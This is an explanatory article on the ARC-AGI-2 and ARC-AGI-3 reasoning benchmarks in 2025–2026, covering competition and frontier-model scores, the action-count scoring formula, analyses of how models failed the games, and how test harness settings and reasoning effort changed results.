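The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles for $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It was a small model with 4 billion weights, which a team from NVIDIA had trained on artificial puzzles and then trained again during the test. A year later the top score was 91.25%, according to press reports of 6 December 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen achieved this score and that four teams passed 85%, the target set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2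 Competition*. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same top score.

The competition entries are built for these puzzles and run under tight limits on computation. Their progress shows that people learned to make much better puzzle solvers, but it is little evidence about general-purpose models, which also improved, and did so earlier. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by December 2025, using GPT-5.2 inside its own software. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

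ARC Prize suspects that practice accounts for part of this. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. New test puzzles are then less novel to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites a line of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that includes "Target is Green (3)". The prompt gave the puzzle only as digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model used ARC-AGI's colour code.

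That is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, which isn't surprising, since Chollet published many of them in 2019. It doesn't show that Google trained on millions of artificial ones, or how many points such training added to the score.

### A game that nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to practise for. It has 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. In the game cd82, one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to recreate the pattern in the top left corner. The player has to work out both the controls and the aim. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply.

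Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, while later ones add others or combine them.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. Many individual attempts failed, and OpenAI estimates from the play logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

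### Counting moves

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level it completes,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a run once the model has used five times the human number, so a completed level is worth at least 4%.

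Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Suppose a model takes as many actions as people do on level 1, twice as many on level 2, and the same number on level 3, then gets stuck on level 4. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30%. Under a separate cap, a model that completes only three levels can't score above 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it takes. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

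The paper puts the maximum score for a single level at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. Under the formula, a model can score 100% on a game without being as efficient as people on every level. For example, a model that is quick enough on the last two of five levels can take 39% more actions than people on the first three and still score 100%.

This score measures much more than rule induction. A model can find every rule and still score badly because it misjudged the goal, planned a poor route or used too many moves exploring.

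### How early models failed

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, on the games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The winner of a 2025 contest on a smaller trial version had scored 12.6% on three hidden games with a much simpler approach, training a small image-recognition network to predict which actions would change the screen. The games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the frontier models were exploring badly.

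ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find how the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, went wrong. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. Opus 4.7 identified by step 4 of the game cd82 that one key turned the bucket, and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint. It never inferred that turning the bucket and then dipping it would copy the pattern.

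Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, so it spent its moves testing things that the game didn't do.

Sometimes a model completed a level while misunderstanding the game's rules. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Early successes similarly misled many people in Wason's experiment.

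Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when the theory was wrong, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but then went on considering Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary runs, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode meant to produce fuller explanations, and it may have played differently in that mode.

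### What the test software threw away

Some of these failures may have come from the *harness*, the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do during a test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already beaten Pokémon FireRed, a much longer game. OpenAI investigated this discrepancy and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

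It found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and any brief notes in its visible replies, but it had to work the game out again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 grids at a time.

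OpenAI changed both things with *retained reasoning*, which keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and *compaction*, which replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Much of its earlier reasoning had repeated things it had already worked out.

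OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change, so it's unclear how much of the result came from keeping the reasoning and how much from keeping a better record of the game. The company also benefits from a higher score. But Chollet largely accepted its argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as calling such settings fair if they are available to all users and weren't developed for this test, and if everyone reports them and the cost.

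ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. The *standard harness* is the same for every company's models and carries forward only what the model writes down. The *Provider Adapter* uses each company's own tools for managing a long conversation, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction.

Neither condition includes software written for these games, which can have a much larger effect. After seeing only three of the public games, researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its history with Python code. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game it had not been built around, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. ARC Prize concludes that models could read the grids and use the controls, but that a good score with a custom harness on some games doesn't carry over to others.

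### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
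| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The June score comes from *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026), and Faisal reports the standard scores for the last three models. ARC Prize's results list doesn't name the harness used for each score. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, because it is far above the model's standard score, and the 30.2% for Opus 5 dates from before ARC Prize reported both standard and Provider Adapter scores.

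The headline comparison in September was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch story had made the mistake of comparing them directly. In the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in under two months, so the harness explains only part of the difference.

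The harness also changes which model scores best. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by 2 in the other.

Models that did well on the grid puzzles still did poorly in the games. GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, the smaller Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 and scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Models apparently find it much easier to infer a rule from well-chosen pairs than to choose actions that reveal one, though the games also require memory and planning.

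### Astra's notes and moves

Astra's replays in the standard harness show what it chose to write down. The notes in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are short and look like code:

| Note | What it records |
|---|---|
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan: three changes to two coloured mechanisms, in order |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click for each operation |
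| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The player's position, direction and load on a given turn |

The foundation had seen other models do this, but found Astra's notes more precise and compact. The notes contain the kind of general statement that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had failed to produce. ARC Prize didn't test whether the notes helped, for instance by deleting them partway through a game or giving them to a weaker model.

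A third harness, called PRO-LONG, also let Astra run code, and Astra wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it built a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This comparison can reveal a wrong rule even when the player isn't deliberately running a negative test.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that models would need far more exploration than people even after the models could finish the games.

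Fewer actions don't necessarily mean faster learning, however. A person can press a key and see what happens in less than a second, and ARC Prize paid its testers a bonus for each game they solved but nothing extra for using few moves. A model can reason at length before each action, and none of that reasoning counts towards the score. The testers also had no scratch pad. Astra needed fewer interactions with the game, which is what the score is meant to measure, but some of that advantage comes from reasoning where a person would simply try something.

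### What the effort settings show

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
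| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, each increase in effort from "low" to "maximum" raised the score, for a total gain of 45 points. The model, the games and the harness stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that more reasoning helped. The maximum setting also cost the least, probably because the model wasted fewer turns.

The "none" row doesn't fit the pattern, since Astra scored twice as high there as at "low". But it isn't clear that "none" meant no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't say what the setting turned off, and OpenAI's developer guide doesn't list a "none" setting for Astra. The score therefore doesn't show that Astra plays better with no reasoning than with a little.

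If "none" did turn off private reasoning, Astra could still reason in its visible reply. The standard harness's prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A plan written before choosing an action, such as the three-step plan above, is a chain-of-thought in the ordinary sense, while a record of the player's position is closer to memory. Reasoning in the visible reply could explain the odd result, because at "low" Astra may have moved some of its thinking from that reply, which the harness keeps, into private reasoning, which it deletes. Counting the words in the visible replies at each setting would test this, but ARC Prize doesn't report those counts.

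The other possibility is that ARC Prize's software sent no effort setting, so the model used its default. This fits the standard harness results, where the score and cost at "none" are close to those at "medium". It fits the Provider Adapter results less well, because costs there fall steadily from "none" to "maximum", as they would if "none" were the lowest setting.

In the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about 3 points of each other. They are so close to the maximum that reasoning had almost no room to help, so they can't show that it is unnecessary. The gap between the harnesses, from 35.2% to 96.7% at "none", is more informative. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to keep, and the rise must have come from a better record of the game. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.6, which gives much of the credit to retained reasoning, would then be incomplete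 for Astra.

None of these runs tests direct answering, which would require a model with its private reasoning turned off to reply with only an action while keeping the full history of the game.

The adapter's speed advantage is clearer. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it finished about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

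### Fixed rules and a known format

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3. This is accurate when the Provider Adapter is used, and in that setup the test can no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't regard it as proof of artificial general intelligence.

The games are easier than most real situations, partly because they are deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so a player can rely on an effect after seeing it once. *Patterns Over Principles* removes that certainty by including examples with errors, and AdaExploreBench does so by changing a rule without warning. The games also have a fixed goal that the software can detect, whereas many real tasks have no agreed end.

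Practice could become a problem here too. The private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, but a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games with the same grid and keys. ARC Prize tries to leave specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect companies' training data. So far, there is no evidence for ARC-AGI-3 comparable to the colour code.

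Systems that run within the competition's limits are further behind. According to Faisal, the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry of 2026 scored 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas.
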